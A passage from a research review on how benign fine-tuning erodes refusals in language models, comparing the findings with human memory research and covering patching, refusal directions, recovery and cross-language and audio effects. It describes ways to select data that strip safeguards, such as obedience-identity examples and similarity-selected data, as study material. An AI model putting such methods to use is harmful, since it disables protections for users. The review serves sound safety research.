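Hsiung and colleagues borrowed their approach from *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), in which He, Xia and Henderson searched ordinary datasets for the examples most likely to remove refusals. He, Xia and Henderson started with 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They compared the model's internal representation of each benign example with its representations of the harmful pairs, and kept the 100 benign examples with the highest average similarity. They also tried matching gradients. Fine-tuning on these small subsets weakened refusals even more than ordinary benign fine-tuning did.

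Hsiung and colleagues repeated the representation-based selection with Llama 2-Chat. Before fine-tuning, the model gave no unsafe replies. It gave unsafe replies to 40.7 per cent of harmful requests after training on the 100 selected Alpaca examples, 52.3 per cent after training on 100 selected Dolly examples, and 75.0 per cent after training on 100 openly harmful examples.

These runs used the same number of examples but changed cue overlap and response conflict together. The harmful pairs include answers, so a benign example can score highly because its question resembles a harmful request or because its answer resembles a compliant reply to one. The selected Alpaca examples were mostly requests for lists. "Give three tips for staying healthy" has the same form as many harmful requests, and a numbered list of tips has the same form as many harmful answers. The selection may therefore favor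 examples with both high overlap and a strongly conflicting response. The cue-overlap prediction is that such examples do the most damage, but the experiment can't show how much of the damage comes from overlap. Matching by gradients is even weaker evidence, because gradient overlap predicts forgetting almost by definition.

Hsiung and colleagues also found that training on examples similar to each other could do more damage to safety. They sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters of similar examples and took 100 at random from a cluster of list requests. Training on these produced unsafe replies to 56.3 per cent of requests, 16 percentage points more than training on examples chosen for their likeness to harmful data. With a cluster from Dolly, the figure was 68.7 per cent. They suggest that a model adapts too narrowly to uniform data and loses its earlier training.

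Under the linear model, the damage could also come from the format of the list requests. They cover subjects from healthy living to website design, so most of the change should go to the features of their shared format, which some harmful requests also have. A researcher could decide between the two explanations by training on an equally uniform cluster whose format never occurs in harmful requests. The Dolly cluster comes close, since many of its examples ask the model to sort names into categories, and it did more damage than the list requests. That favours narrow adaptation, and some other studies have also found that similarity does not predict the damage.

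### Helpful answers compared with refusals

The cue-overlap prediction also requires the new response to conflict with the old one. The simplest test is to keep the requests fixed and change only the responses. If conflict matters, training on helpful answers should remove more refusals than training on refusals does.

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes an attempt to compare models fine-tuned on helpful answers with models fine-tuned on refusals. The models trained on refusals began to refuse indiscriminately, which gave them good safety scores but made them useless for comparison. The helpful set also contained 1,000 distinct answers, while the two refusal sets contained only 1 and 154. A fair control would need refusals as varied as the helpful answers, and a model that could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones after training on them.

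## Is the refusal erased or only outcompeted?

When people fail to recall NORTH, experimenters can only infer from their answers whether competition or unlearning caused the failure. Researchers studying a language model can also read its internal activity and retrain as many copies as they like.

If fine-tuning only makes compliance stronger than refusal, a harmful request should still produce a refusal signal inside the model, and a little training should bring refusals back. If fine-tuning has erased the refusal, the signal should be absent, and the model should need about as much training as one that never learned to refuse. Unlearning only weakens the link between the request and the refusal, so the signal should be weaker but still present, and the model should relearn to refuse more slowly than in the first case but faster than in the second.

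To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise the harm, be able to produce a refusal, and connect the two. It could lose only the connection, much as McGovern's participants lost the pairings but kept the words. Evidence that a model still recognises harmful requests therefore rules out erasure of that recognition, but it doesn't favour competition over unlearning as the reason the model stops refusing.

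### Reading the signals layer by layer

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which revises an internal representation. After the last layer, the model converts the representation into a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. Guo and colleagues applied this conversion after each layer, a technique called the logit lens, to get a rough picture of what the model would write if processing stopped there. They took the highest score among a set of refusal words at the point where the reply begins and subtracted the highest score among a set of compliance words, so a positive margin means that refusal is ahead.

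In the model trained on 10,000 refusals, the refusal score grew through the late layers and finished above the compliance score. After the same model was fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, so the refusal score never exceeded it.

This looks like response competition, and the arithmetic is close to the SAM rule. A model turns scores into probabilities as follows:

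chance of a word = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all words

If e^(score) is the strength of a response, the softmax divides that strength by the total strength of all responses, which is the same ratio that Mensink and Raaijmakers used for people. Suppose only two openings matter, "Sorry" with a score of 5 and "Sure" with a score of 3. The chance of "Sorry" is then 88 per cent. If fine-tuning raises the score of "Sure" to 7, the chance of "Sorry" drops to 12 per cent, although its score is still 5.

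Lowering "Sorry" from 5 to 1 would have the same effect, because only the difference between the two scores counts. The layer readings favour the first explanation, but they don't rule out some weakening. Guo and colleagues found that the refusal score still rises, but it could be rising less than before.

### Swapping activity between two copies

To test which layers cause the change, Guo and colleagues used activation patching. They gave the same harmful request to the model before and after fine-tuning. At one layer, and only at the position where the reply begins, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activity with the original model's activity, then let the remaining layers finish the calculation. They measured the result as a share of the lost margin:

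share restored = (margin after the swap − fine-tuned margin) ÷ (original margin − fine-tuned margin)

The share grew with depth and reached 96.9 per cent at the last layer. Swapping in the other direction, from the fine-tuned model to the original, made the original's margin negative. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning leaves the recognition of harm in place and disrupts the late step that turns this recognition into a refusal.

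The 96.9 per cent is weaker evidence than it seems. Only the conversion to scores remains after the last layer, so copying the original model's final activity almost guarantees the original model's answer, wherever the damage arose. The weaker effect of swaps at earlier layers is more informative because it suggests that the later layers' altered weights matter too. But early swaps could also be less effective because the later layers still draw on the fine-tuned model's activity at every other position in the request.

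Guo and colleagues also measured sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. In one component of the last layer, fine-tuning multiplied the sharpness for refusals by 11.2, compared with about 1.2 for science questions. They take this as a sign that the route to refusal has become fragile. However, they calculated sharpness from the gradients on refusals, and these gradients tend to grow when a model gives refusals a low probability. The increase may therefore be as much a result of the model refusing less as a cause of it.

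### Does the model still recognise harm?

Several studies support the idea that a model's recognition of harm survives. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes two directions in a model's internal activity, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. Pushing the activity along the harmfulness direction can lead a model to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without reversing the model's judgement of harm. Training a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on that judgement.

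Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, looked for the same separation after benign fine-tuning. They took the difference between Llama 3's average activity on harmless and harmful prompts as a direction for harm, and the difference between its activity on compliant and refusing replies as a direction for compliance. They measured how far harmful requests from DirectHarm4 lay along each direction. After fine-tuning, the requests had barely moved along the harm direction but lay considerably further along the compliance direction. Harmful and harmless prompts still formed clearly separate groups in a plot of the model's representations.

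The separation between harmful and benign prompts may owe little to safety training. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that the two also stayed separable after harmful fine-tuning, but that base models with no safety training separated them almost as well. What survives may therefore be knowledge from pre-training, and it could also partly reflect vocabulary. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested simple classifiers that detect harm from a model's activity. On an independent set of prompts, the classifiers flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

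Other researchers have found changes in the representations themselves. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning rotated the directions for harmfulness by 54.4 degrees on average. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025), the refusal direction drifted throughout ordinary instruction fine-tuning, most in the early stages. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri propose that fine-tuning may move harmful requests away from the region of activity that triggers refusal, or change the shape of that region.

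A direction can turn without the model losing the information. In the probe study, classifiers trained on base models stayed about as accurate on later versions of those models, although the harm direction had turned by up to 35 degrees. Even after a turn of 54.4 degrees, the new direction has a cosine of 0.58 with the old one. However, the remaining layers may be unable to use the turned signal, and a model could fail to refuse for that reason.

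The clearest report of lost recognition comes from guard models, which screen requests for other systems. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 Alpaca examples and measured how well the models' activity separated harmful from benign prompts.

| Guard model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Separation after fine-tuning |
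|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% | 0% | Fell to 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | – | – | Fell from 0.62 to 0.47 |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | Rose from 0.97 to 1.01 |

Granite Guardian's replies neither refused nor complied, and its separation was exactly zero, so harmful and benign prompts produced the same average activity. Both results suggest that the model had broken down altogether, rather than losing only its ability to distinguish harmful prompts. WildGuard lost most of its refusals while its separation stayed intact, as the routing account predicts, although the test had 20 prompts and the decline was six replies. Llama Guard's result falls between these two, so recognition can weaken in at least some models.

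The evidence suggests that ordinary chat models mostly keep their ability to recognise harm after short benign fine-tuning. They may also keep the ability to act on a refusal signal. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that putting Llama 2's original refusal direction back into a copy fine-tuned on medical data lowered the success score of an automated attack called GCG from 31 to 4. But this copy already refused plain harmful requests before the repair, so the result is weak evidence about models that have lost most of their refusals.

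### How quickly refusals return

In both model families that Guo and colleagues tested, 10 safety examples were enough to reduce the attack success rate to zero after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples. After 5,000 benign examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Guo and colleagues also started the model's reply with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", with no further training. This lowered attack success from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the Llama model with 10,000 extra refusals, and from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in the model with 256 extra safety examples.

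Starting a reply with "I'm sorry" is like giving a participant the first letters of NORTH. A model that has just written those words is likely to continue with a refusal because refusals usually follow them, whether or not the model still connects harm with refusing. The difference between the two models is better evidence because both received the same hint. The model with more safety training benefited more, which suggests that some of that training had survived.

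In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) restored refusals by training models ten times on a single example, which an algorithm chose from 256 candidates. The example pairs a question about bypassing security checks with a two-sentence refusal. The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, for models fine-tuned on the SAMSum conversations.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After SAMSum | After one refusal |
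|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5 | 30.9 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 45.2 | 18.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1 | 33.9 | 10.3 |

The pattern was the same after fine-tuning on maths problems or database queries, and the models kept almost all of their new skill. Each model finished slightly below its starting rate. If the example had taught a new habit of refusing everything, all three rates should have dropped close to zero. Mistral's return to roughly its old level looks more like the recovery of earlier learning, though models may also differ in how much they learn from one example.

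To measure savings here, researchers would need to take a model that had never learned to refuse, train it on the same one or ten examples, and compare it with these models. Without that comparison, fast recovery could mean that refusing is easy to teach to any model that already recognises harm.

### Spurious forgetting

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, ran a stricter test of what survives. They first trained a small model on statements about 100,000 invented people, including each person's birthday, university and employer. They then taught it to answer questions about those people, and finally taught it the answers to questions about 20,000 new people.

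Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100 to about 10 per cent. At various points during training, the researchers copied the model, retrained the copy on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Because the retraining contained no facts about the people in the test, correct answers had to come from earlier learning. Accuracy returned to nearly 100 per cent in copies from the first 150 steps, and to 96 per cent in copies from the end of training, tens of thousands of steps later.

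Zheng and colleagues call the loss spurious forgetting. They argue that performance depends on both knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task, and that the model had lost only the alignment. They saw a similar effect with safety. Training Llama 2-Chat on ten examples that taught it to identify as an absolutely obedient agent reduced its safety score from 100 per cent to zero, and training it on ten refusals raised the score back to about 99 per cent. The obedience examples were designed to weaken refusals, so this was not ordinary benign fine-tuning.

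But in the comparison with refusals, a fact about a person corresponds to the recognition of harm, and the habit of answering questions about that fact corresponds to the habit of refusing. Zheng and colleagues showed that the facts survived, but they had to teach the habit again. They also found that the first 150 steps moved the weights within nearly the same space as the original question training, and that the gradients for the two sets of questions pointed in opposite directions. They describe these steps as undoing the earlier alignment, which in psychological terms is closer to unlearning than to competition.

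Zheng and colleagues also trace the problem to the bottom layers, which process the input first, whereas Guo and colleagues trace it to the last ones. Freezing the six bottom layers reduced the rate of unsafe replies after the obedience training from 99.8 to 1.2 per cent. Both findings can be true, because a change near the bottom alters everything the upper layers receive, and its effect on the reply may become visible only at the top. Freezing any six layers might also protect refusals, because it leaves fewer weights free to change.

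### Fast suppression and slow drift

Even if refusals survive short fine-tuning, longer training might erase them. Luo, Lee and colleagues studied this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (2026), using an artificial grammar so that they knew exactly what the model had learned. Each sequence starts as one symbol, and in each of four rounds every symbol expands into a pair, giving 16 symbols in the end. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable pairs it could expand into, much like synonyms. After the model had learned the whole grammar, the researchers fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of each symbol's six pairs.

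The model soon stopped producing the deleted expansions. To test whether it could still interpret them, Luo and colleagues replaced a permitted expansion in the input with a deleted synonym and compared the internal representations. The representations remained almost identical long after the output had changed. The model could also still use deleted expansions earlier in a sequence to predict what came next. Both abilities deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training.

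The two kinds of forgetting responded differently to the learning rate. The researchers used a training algorithm that makes each step roughly as large as the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. If the steps all push a weight in the same direction, they add up. If their directions are random, they partly cancel:

distance after steady steps ≈ learning rate × number of steps

distance after random steps ≈ learning rate × √(number of steps)

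The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is proportional to 1 ÷ (learning rate) if the steps are steady, and to 1 ÷ (learning rate)² if they are random. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth therefore makes steady change take ten times as many steps and random drift a hundred times as many. Luo and colleagues tested three learning rates over a tenfold range and found that the suppression of output scaled like steady change, while the loss of representations scaled like random drift.

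They then changed the training so that it stopped pushing down expansions that were already improbable. The representations drifted just as before, so continued suppression was not eroding them. When the weights were pulled back strongly enough towards their original values, the representations were preserved, and the model still stopped producing the deleted expansions.

Luo and colleagues also retrained copies of the model on the full grammar and compared them with an untrained network, which the studies of refusals did not do. Copies taken between the fast and slow stages relearned the deleted expansions at the upper three levels of the grammar faster than the untrained network learned them. By the end of fine-tuning, this advantage remained only at the top level. The result comes from a single run. Relearning began to slow before the representations had changed much, because the suppression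 had deepened, so slow relearning does not prove erasure.

In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues trained a model with about 34 million weights on documents that mixed English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but its representations of French began to deteriorate only after about 100. A copy taken at 100 steps recovered its French almost immediately, while copies taken at 1,000 steps or later needed almost as much training as a model that had seen only English. In larger models trained to write code, the researchers found the same gap between losing the behaviour and losing the representations only in some cases.

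None of these experiments involved refusals. In the grammar, permitted and deleted expansions are alternatives for the same symbol, so every example favours one over the other, whereas benign fine-tuning data contain no harmful requests. The drift has a more general explanation, which is that training steps contain random error that accumulates in whatever the new data don't help to maintain. Training on everyday instructions does little to maintain a model's responses to harmful requests. Its recognition of harm might last longer, if the model also uses it to process ordinary text about crime or illness.

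### Competition first, erasure later?

Together, these results suggest that compliance first outcompetes a refusal that is still largely present, and that long training then gradually removes what the refusal depends on. Guo and colleagues similarly distinguish an early collapse, which LoRA reduced, from a later, cumulative loss, which it did not prevent.

The evidence for early competition is stronger than the evidence for later erasure. Guo and colleagues' shortest runs lasted 25 steps, and both the layer readings and the quick recovery are evidence against erasure. After their longest runs, of about 1,250 steps, 50 safety examples still restored refusals, even in models whose general knowledge had nearly collapsed. Needing 50 examples instead of 10 is consistent with a deeper loss. But the researchers checked the repaired models with tests of knowledge and reading, which would not show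 whether the models had begun to refuse harmless requests. On yes-or-no reading questions, one repaired Llama model scored 10.6 points lower than before the repair. The evidence for eventual erasure therefore comes mainly from Luo and colleagues' small models.

"Competition" may also be too specific a name for the first stage. In the earlier example with a maths problem, training left the weight on "forgery" intact and offset it through "request format". Training could have lowered the refusal score by the same amount by reducing the "forgery" weight, which would be unlearning. A large network spreads each response over many shared weights, so competition and unlearning probably happen at once.

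Cue overlap should predict which refusals a model loses in short fine-tuning better than which it loses in very long training, because fast and slow forgetting have different causes. Steady updates cause the fast loss, and their effect on an old response depends on how much the new data overlaps and conflicts with it. Random error causes the slow loss, which continued in the grammar experiment even after the new data had stopped pushing against the old responses.

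### Recovery in people and in models

Fast relearning is the closest parallel with human memory, but like savings in people, it could occur whether the old learning was outcompeted or unlearned. Recovery over time has no parallel in models. People's recall of a first list can catch up with their recall of the second after a day or two without practice, but a model's weights stay fixed when nobody trains it. A model that has lost its refusals will therefore be just as likely to answer the same harmful request a year later.

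Mensink and Raaijmakers attributed the recovery of human memories to a drifting context. A model's context doesn't drift by itself, but a user or developer can change it by altering the prompt. For example, starting the reply with "I'm sorry" brought back many refusals without retraining.

Further training can also revive an old skill. When Zheng and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model on eight tasks in turn, accuracy on an earlier task sometimes fell to zero and then rebounded while the model was learning another. On a graph, this would look like a person's spontaneous recovery after time spent on other activities. But the model's weights were changing throughout, and training on a later task that needed a similar kind of answer could have retaught the earlier one.

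## Where do cue-overlap predictions fail?

Cue overlap should predict lost refusals best after short fine-tuning, before random drift adds damage. Guo and colleagues tested a closely related prediction in short runs. They ranked the examples in Alpaca by how strongly each one pushes a model towards answering harmful requests, then fine-tuned on the 100 lowest-ranked examples. If this push, which they call gradient conflict, causes the loss of refusals, a model trained on these examples should keep most of its refusals.

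### Benign examples chosen for low conflict

One ranking used the gradient version of He, Xia and Henderson's selection method. A low score means that training on the example moves the weights in a different direction from training to comply with harmful requests. The other used Guan, Hu and colleagues' 2025 method for finding outliers in benign data. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent.

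| Safety training added | Before | 100 random examples | Lowest conflict, gradient ranking | Lowest conflict, outlier ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| 256 examples | 0 | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| 10,000 refusals | 0 | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Under the gradient ranking, low-conflict examples did less damage than random ones in every row, but they still caused 65 to 86 per cent of the increase that random examples caused. Under the outlier ranking, low-conflict examples did slightly more damage than random ones in the model with the most safety training.

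Guo and colleagues describe the damage from random, high-conflict and low-conflict examples as comparable, and conclude that conflict can't be the main cause. They give no attack success rates for the high-conflict examples. They also write that conflict affects how severe the damage is, which fits the table better, because a drop from 83.0 to 54.2 per cent is large even though no developer would accept the result.

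The cue-overlap prediction could still be correct despite these figures. The low-conflict examples are still instructions with helpful answers, in the same template as the rest of Alpaca, so the ranking varied only part of the overlap. Most of the loss of refusals could come from what all the examples share. But if so, a developer choosing among ordinary instructions would gain little from measuring overlap, because even the best choice leaves a model that answers half of all harmful requests.

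### Fine-tuning in one language, testing in another

Language is a convenient cue to vary in an experiment because translation changes the words but leaves the meaning mostly unchanged. For *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini write 1,000 everyday instructions with answers in English and translate them into eight other languages. They used LoRA to fine-tune six small models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 families, with each run making one pass through the data in a single language. They tested every model on 440 harmful requests in English and on translations of those requests, checked by native speakers, into the language of its fine-tuning.

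If overlap in wording causes the loss, fine-tuning on English data should remove the most refusals on the English test. Portuguese should come next because it shares an alphabet and many related words with English, and Hindi, which uses a different script, should remove the fewest. Hawkins and colleagues give exact attack success rates for these three languages in the smaller models.

| Model | Fine-tuned in | English test: before | English test: after | Own-language test: before | Own-language test: after |
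|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2 | 65.5 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2 | 72.0 | 17.7 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2 | 76.8 | 16.6 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5 | 38.4 | – | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5 | 49.5 | 13.2 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5 | 50.5 | 23.0 | 13.7 |

On the English test, both models show the reverse of the predicted order. Fine-tuning on Hindi data also did more damage in English than in Hindi. In Gemma, it raised attack success by 46.6 points on the English test and 25.4 on the Hindi test. In Llama, it raised attack success by 16.0 points in English and lowered it by 9.3 in Hindi. When Hawkins and colleagues cut the strength of the LoRA updates to a quarter, Llama kept the reversed order, but in Gemma, English and Hindi data did about the same damage and Portuguese data did the least.

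Other models fit the prediction better. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B in English hardly changed its behaviour in English. Fine-tuning it in another language usually made it refuse more in English, but attack success in that language rose sharply, quadrupling for Portuguese. In a smaller follow-up with Llama 3.1 8B, English data did more damage than Hindi data on the English test.

Hawkins and colleagues also report that, in two-thirds of cases, a model tested in the language of its fine-tuning showed a larger relative rise in attack success rate than the English-trained model did in English. This is weak evidence for overlap, because a relative rise depends on the starting rate. After Portuguese fine-tuning, Gemma 3 1B's attack success rate rose to 3.4 times its starting value in Portuguese and 2.4 times in English, but the rises in percentage points were nearly equal, at 42.6 and 41.8.

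A complete test would also need results for the missing combinations, such as a model fine-tuned in English and tested in Hindi. Two languages give two matched and two mismatched combinations, and the prediction is that attack success rises more in total across the matched ones. For Llama 3.2 1B, the matched changes add up to −5.4 points (3.9 in English and −9.3 in Hindi), while fine-tuning on Hindi data raised attack success in English by 16.0 points. The matched total could be higher only if English data lowered attack success in Hindi by more than 21.4 points, from 23.0 to below 1.6 per cent, which seems unlikely. For Gemma 3 1B, the matched total would be higher if English data raised attack success in Hindi by less than 14.1 points, so the question remains open.

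Reviewers found only 1 per cent of a sample of the Hindi training examples inaccurate, so poor translation doesn't explain the Hindi results. They found 17 per cent inaccurate for Irish, which makes the Irish results harder to interpret. Fine-tuning on Hindi data lowered the success rate of English attacks on Qwen 3 0.6B from 83.2 to 36.5 per cent, but the fine-tuned versions of this model also answered fewer harmless requests, so the model had probably deteriorated.

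### Close in meaning or close in sound

Two spoken questions can be similar because they share a topic or because they share a speaker. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) compared such kinds of similarity in three models that take speech as input, in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*. They selected the harmless spoken questions closest to a set of harmful ones. They measured closeness in meaning by comparing transcripts, and closeness in sound with a speech model sensitive to the speaker, intonation and recording conditions. They also used each audio model's own encoder, the component that turns sound into an internal representation.

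The table shows attack success rates on spoken harmful requests, in per cent, after fine-tuning on a quarter of the collection.

| Model | Before | Random quarter | Closest in meaning | Closest in sound | Closest by own encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6 | 5.4 | 87.1 | 34.6 | 58.1 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7 | 13.9 | 20.2 | 2.9 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2 | 5.2 | 9.4 | 23.5 | 30.1 |

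Selecting recordings by closeness in meaning did the most damage in Kimi-Audio, but in Qwen2.5-Omni, selecting them by closeness in sound did more than twice as much damage as selecting them by meaning. In Audio Flamingo 3, recordings selected with the model's own encoder did no more damage than random ones. On a second collection of harmful requests they did less, with an attack success rate of 17.3 per cent against 19.6 per cent for random recordings. Random recordings also did more damage when Roh and colleagues used half or three-quarters of the collection.

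In Audio Flamingo 3, fine-tuning on the quarter of recordings that sounded most like harmful ones lowered attack success to 2.9 per cent. Fine-tuning on the quarter that sounded least like them also lowered it, to 6.0 per cent, while a random quarter raised it. Random selection also did the most damage in most of Hsiung and colleagues' Alpaca comparisons. A steady rise in damage with overlap can't explain this pattern. In Qwen2.5-Omni, training on the recordings that sounded least like harmful ones raised attack success from 0.2 to 10.8 per cent, so distance in sound didn't reliably protect that model either.

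Some of these differences are noise. With randomly selected recordings, Kimi-Audio's rate was 5.4 per cent for a quarter of the recordings, 2.9 for half and 32.7 for three-quarters. The three-quarters closest in meaning gave only 16.9 per cent, although any two selections of that size must share at least two-thirds of their recordings. Gaps of 10 or 15 points therefore need repeated runs before anyone relies on them. The gap between 87.1 and 5.4 per cent is much harder to attribute to chance.

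Roh and colleagues attribute the differences to how each model passes sound to its language model. Audio Flamingo 3 compresses the encoder's output and may discard much of the speaker's voice, while Qwen2.5-Omni passes the output on almost unchanged. The explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and each of the three models behaved differently. The harmful recordings also came from a single speech synthesiser, so "close in sound" may partly mean "close to that synthetic voice". The prediction still fails, because the test requests came from the same synthesiser and so shared that voice as a cue with the training data.

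Roh and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the models on written transcripts of the questions they had selected for meaning. The harmful test requests were spoken, so if cue overlap matters, training on speech should produce a higher attack success rate than training on text. Audio Flamingo 3 fit this prediction, with a rate of 20.2 per cent after speech and 2.1 per cent after text. Qwen2.5-Omni contradicted it, with 9.4 per cent after speech and 16.4 per cent after text.

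### How earlier training changes what overlaps

Two models can treat the same pair of inputs differently because they learned the inputs in a different order. Holton and colleagues had already found that the size of a network's starting weights determines whether two tasks share representations. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) changed only the order of pretraining in small two-layer networks.

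The networks learned to copy either the first or the last symbol of a short string. Each input contained four solved examples followed by an unsolved string, and the network had to infer from the examples which symbol to copy. In balanced pretraining, the two tasks were equally common throughout. In imbalanced pretraining, one task started at 90 per cent of the data and gradually fell to half. Bruijns and colleagues then trained each network to refuse one task, while still training it to perform the other on a tenth of the data.

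After imbalanced pretraining, the networks learned to refuse the chosen task and kept performing the other. After balanced pretraining, refusal spread strongly to the task they should have kept performing, especially early in fine-tuning. The strings and the refusal training were the same in both cases, so comparing the inputs could not have predicted the difference.

To find the cause, Bruijns and colleagues disabled the second layer's attention component, which moves information between positions in the input. In the balanced networks, accuracy fell to 51.9 per cent on copying the first symbol and to 42.9 per cent on copying the last, so both tasks had depended on it. In the imbalanced networks, accuracy fell to 2.1 per cent on copying the first symbol but stayed at 99.1 per cent on copying the last. Refusal training built on whichever components already performed the task, so refusing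 one task interfered with the other when the same component served both.

Bruijns and colleagues included all 100 imbalanced networks but only 22 of the 100 balanced ones, because the rest didn't learn both tasks well enough, so the balanced group may be unusual. However, when they varied the training settings, refusal spread less in networks with more specialised components, including the few balanced networks that had developed them. This suggests that the separation matters more than the order that usually produces it.

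They also trained networks on short profiles of invented people, with rules such as "everyone called Bob is a builder." The pretraining data for two groups of networks contained the same number of rule-breaking profiles, spread evenly for one group and concentrated late for the other. After fine-tuning on profiles that obeyed the rules, both groups rarely broke them when generating text freely, but when a prompt called for a particular rule, the group with evenly spread violations broke it more often.

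These experiments concern refusals and rules that spread too far or too little, not the loss of refusals. If learning to refuse spreads through shared components, learning to comply probably does too, but Bruijns and colleagues did not test that. *Safety Offset Learning* reports that, in larger models, training that conflicts with refusal on benign inputs spreads little to harmful requests when the model can tie the conflict to a narrow surface feature.

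People who fine-tune a downloaded model usually know little about the order of its pretraining. Two models could respond differently to the same fine-tuning data for reasons that can't be found in that data.

### Forecasting which examples a model will forget

*What Will My Model Forget?* (Jin and Ren, 2024) describes a language model that answered a question about research methods wrongly until a few steps of training corrected it. After that training, the model no longer correctly answered a question about whether two sentences on losing weight mean the same thing. The wording of the two questions has no obvious connection.

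Jin and Ren tried to forecast such losses. They corrected one error at a time and checked which of several thousand earlier examples the model now got wrong, usually between 1 and 10 per cent of them. One forecast came from the update equation, rearranged so that the learning rate cancels out:

change in old output ≈ (old gradient · new gradient) ÷ (new gradient · new gradient) × change in new output

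In the earlier example with a maths problem that shares one of its two features with a harmful request, the ratio is 1/2 and the maths score changes by −1, so the formula correctly gives a change of −0.5 in the refusal score. In a large network, calculating the gradients for every possible output takes a lot of computation, except when training changes only the final layer. In that case, the gradients are the internal representations that enter that layer. Jin and Ren used these representations in every case, including when training changed more of the model.

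They compared this forecast with two others. One ignored the new example and flagged the old examples that the model had forgotten most often after other corrections. The other used a similarity measure trained on past cases of forgetting. The scores below, out of 100, combine the share of flagged examples that the model forgot with the share of forgotten examples that the forecast flagged.

| Weights trained | Model | Gradient formula | Past frequency | Trained similarity |
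|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | BART0 | 69.6 | 63.0 | 79.3 |
| Final layer | FLAN-T5 Large | 68.4 | 60.0 | 67.8 |
| All | BART0 | 43.3 | 55.8 | 67.2 |
| All | FLAN-T5 Large | 12.7 | 48.4 | 51.5 |

When training changed only the final layer, the formula worked well without any tuning. When training changed every weight, counting how often each example had been forgotten before worked better than the formula in both models, and far better in FLAN-T5. The trained measure did best overall, partly because it also used these counts. Without them, it scored 74.2 for BART0 on familiar kinds of task but 34.9 on unfamiliar ones. The counts alone scored 46.2 on the unfamiliar tasks, so much of what the measure had learned about similarity did not carry over to them.

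A larger study, *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (Jin and Ren, 2024), fine-tuned copies of the open model OLMo on 85 tasks. After each task, it measured how much worse the model had become at predicting each of about 140,000 passages from OLMo's pre-training data. It then compared this damage with four measures of similarity between the task and the passage.

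| Measure of similarity | Correlation with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Shared words | −0.05 |
| Internal representations | 0.02 |
| Gradients of task and passage | 0.06 |
| Passage gradient and actual change in weights | 0.00 |

A correlation of 0.06 accounts for less than half of one per cent of the variation. The last row is the most surprising, because Jin and Ren calculated it knowing how the weights had moved. They had compressed the gradients to save memory, which may have reduced accuracy. They also measured the gradients before training, and a model can change so much over 1,000 steps that those gradients no longer apply.

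A much simpler rule predicted forgetting better. Jin and Ren gave each task a number for how much forgetting it causes and each passage a number for how easily it is forgotten, then multiplied the two. In OLMo, this explained more than half of the variation in forgetting, without considering what a task and a passage have in common. The loss of refusals may follow a similar rule. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed refusals most consistently for requests about malware and fraud, whichever benign dataset they used.

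To forecast the effect of a new task, Jin and Ren measured the damage to 30 passages and estimated the rest from the patterns of earlier tasks. When the new tasks resembled the earlier ones, this method reduced the typical error by 25 per cent in MPT and by 4 per cent in OLMo 7B, compared with a trained measure of similarity in meaning. In OLMo 1B the two methods performed about equally well. The method also requires fine-tuning the model on the new task first, for at least a few steps.

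These results concern pre-training passages, not refusals, and such simple rules fitted newer models less well. Even with three numbers for each task and each passage, the rules explained about 65 per cent of the variation in OLMo 2, compared with more than 88 per cent in the older Pythia and MPT models. The relation between a given task and passage may therefore matter more in current models than in those where Jin and Ren found almost no role for similarity.

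### When the measure repeats the result

Shared wording, language and voice have one great advantage as measures of overlap, which is that a developer can check them before training. They are also often wrong. Measures taken inside the model seem to be the obvious replacement, since they reflect what the model does with an input. For gradients, though, the update equation makes the match nearly automatic. Over a whole training run, it becomes a sum:

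total change in old output ≈ sum over all steps of (learning rate × error × gradient overlap at that step)

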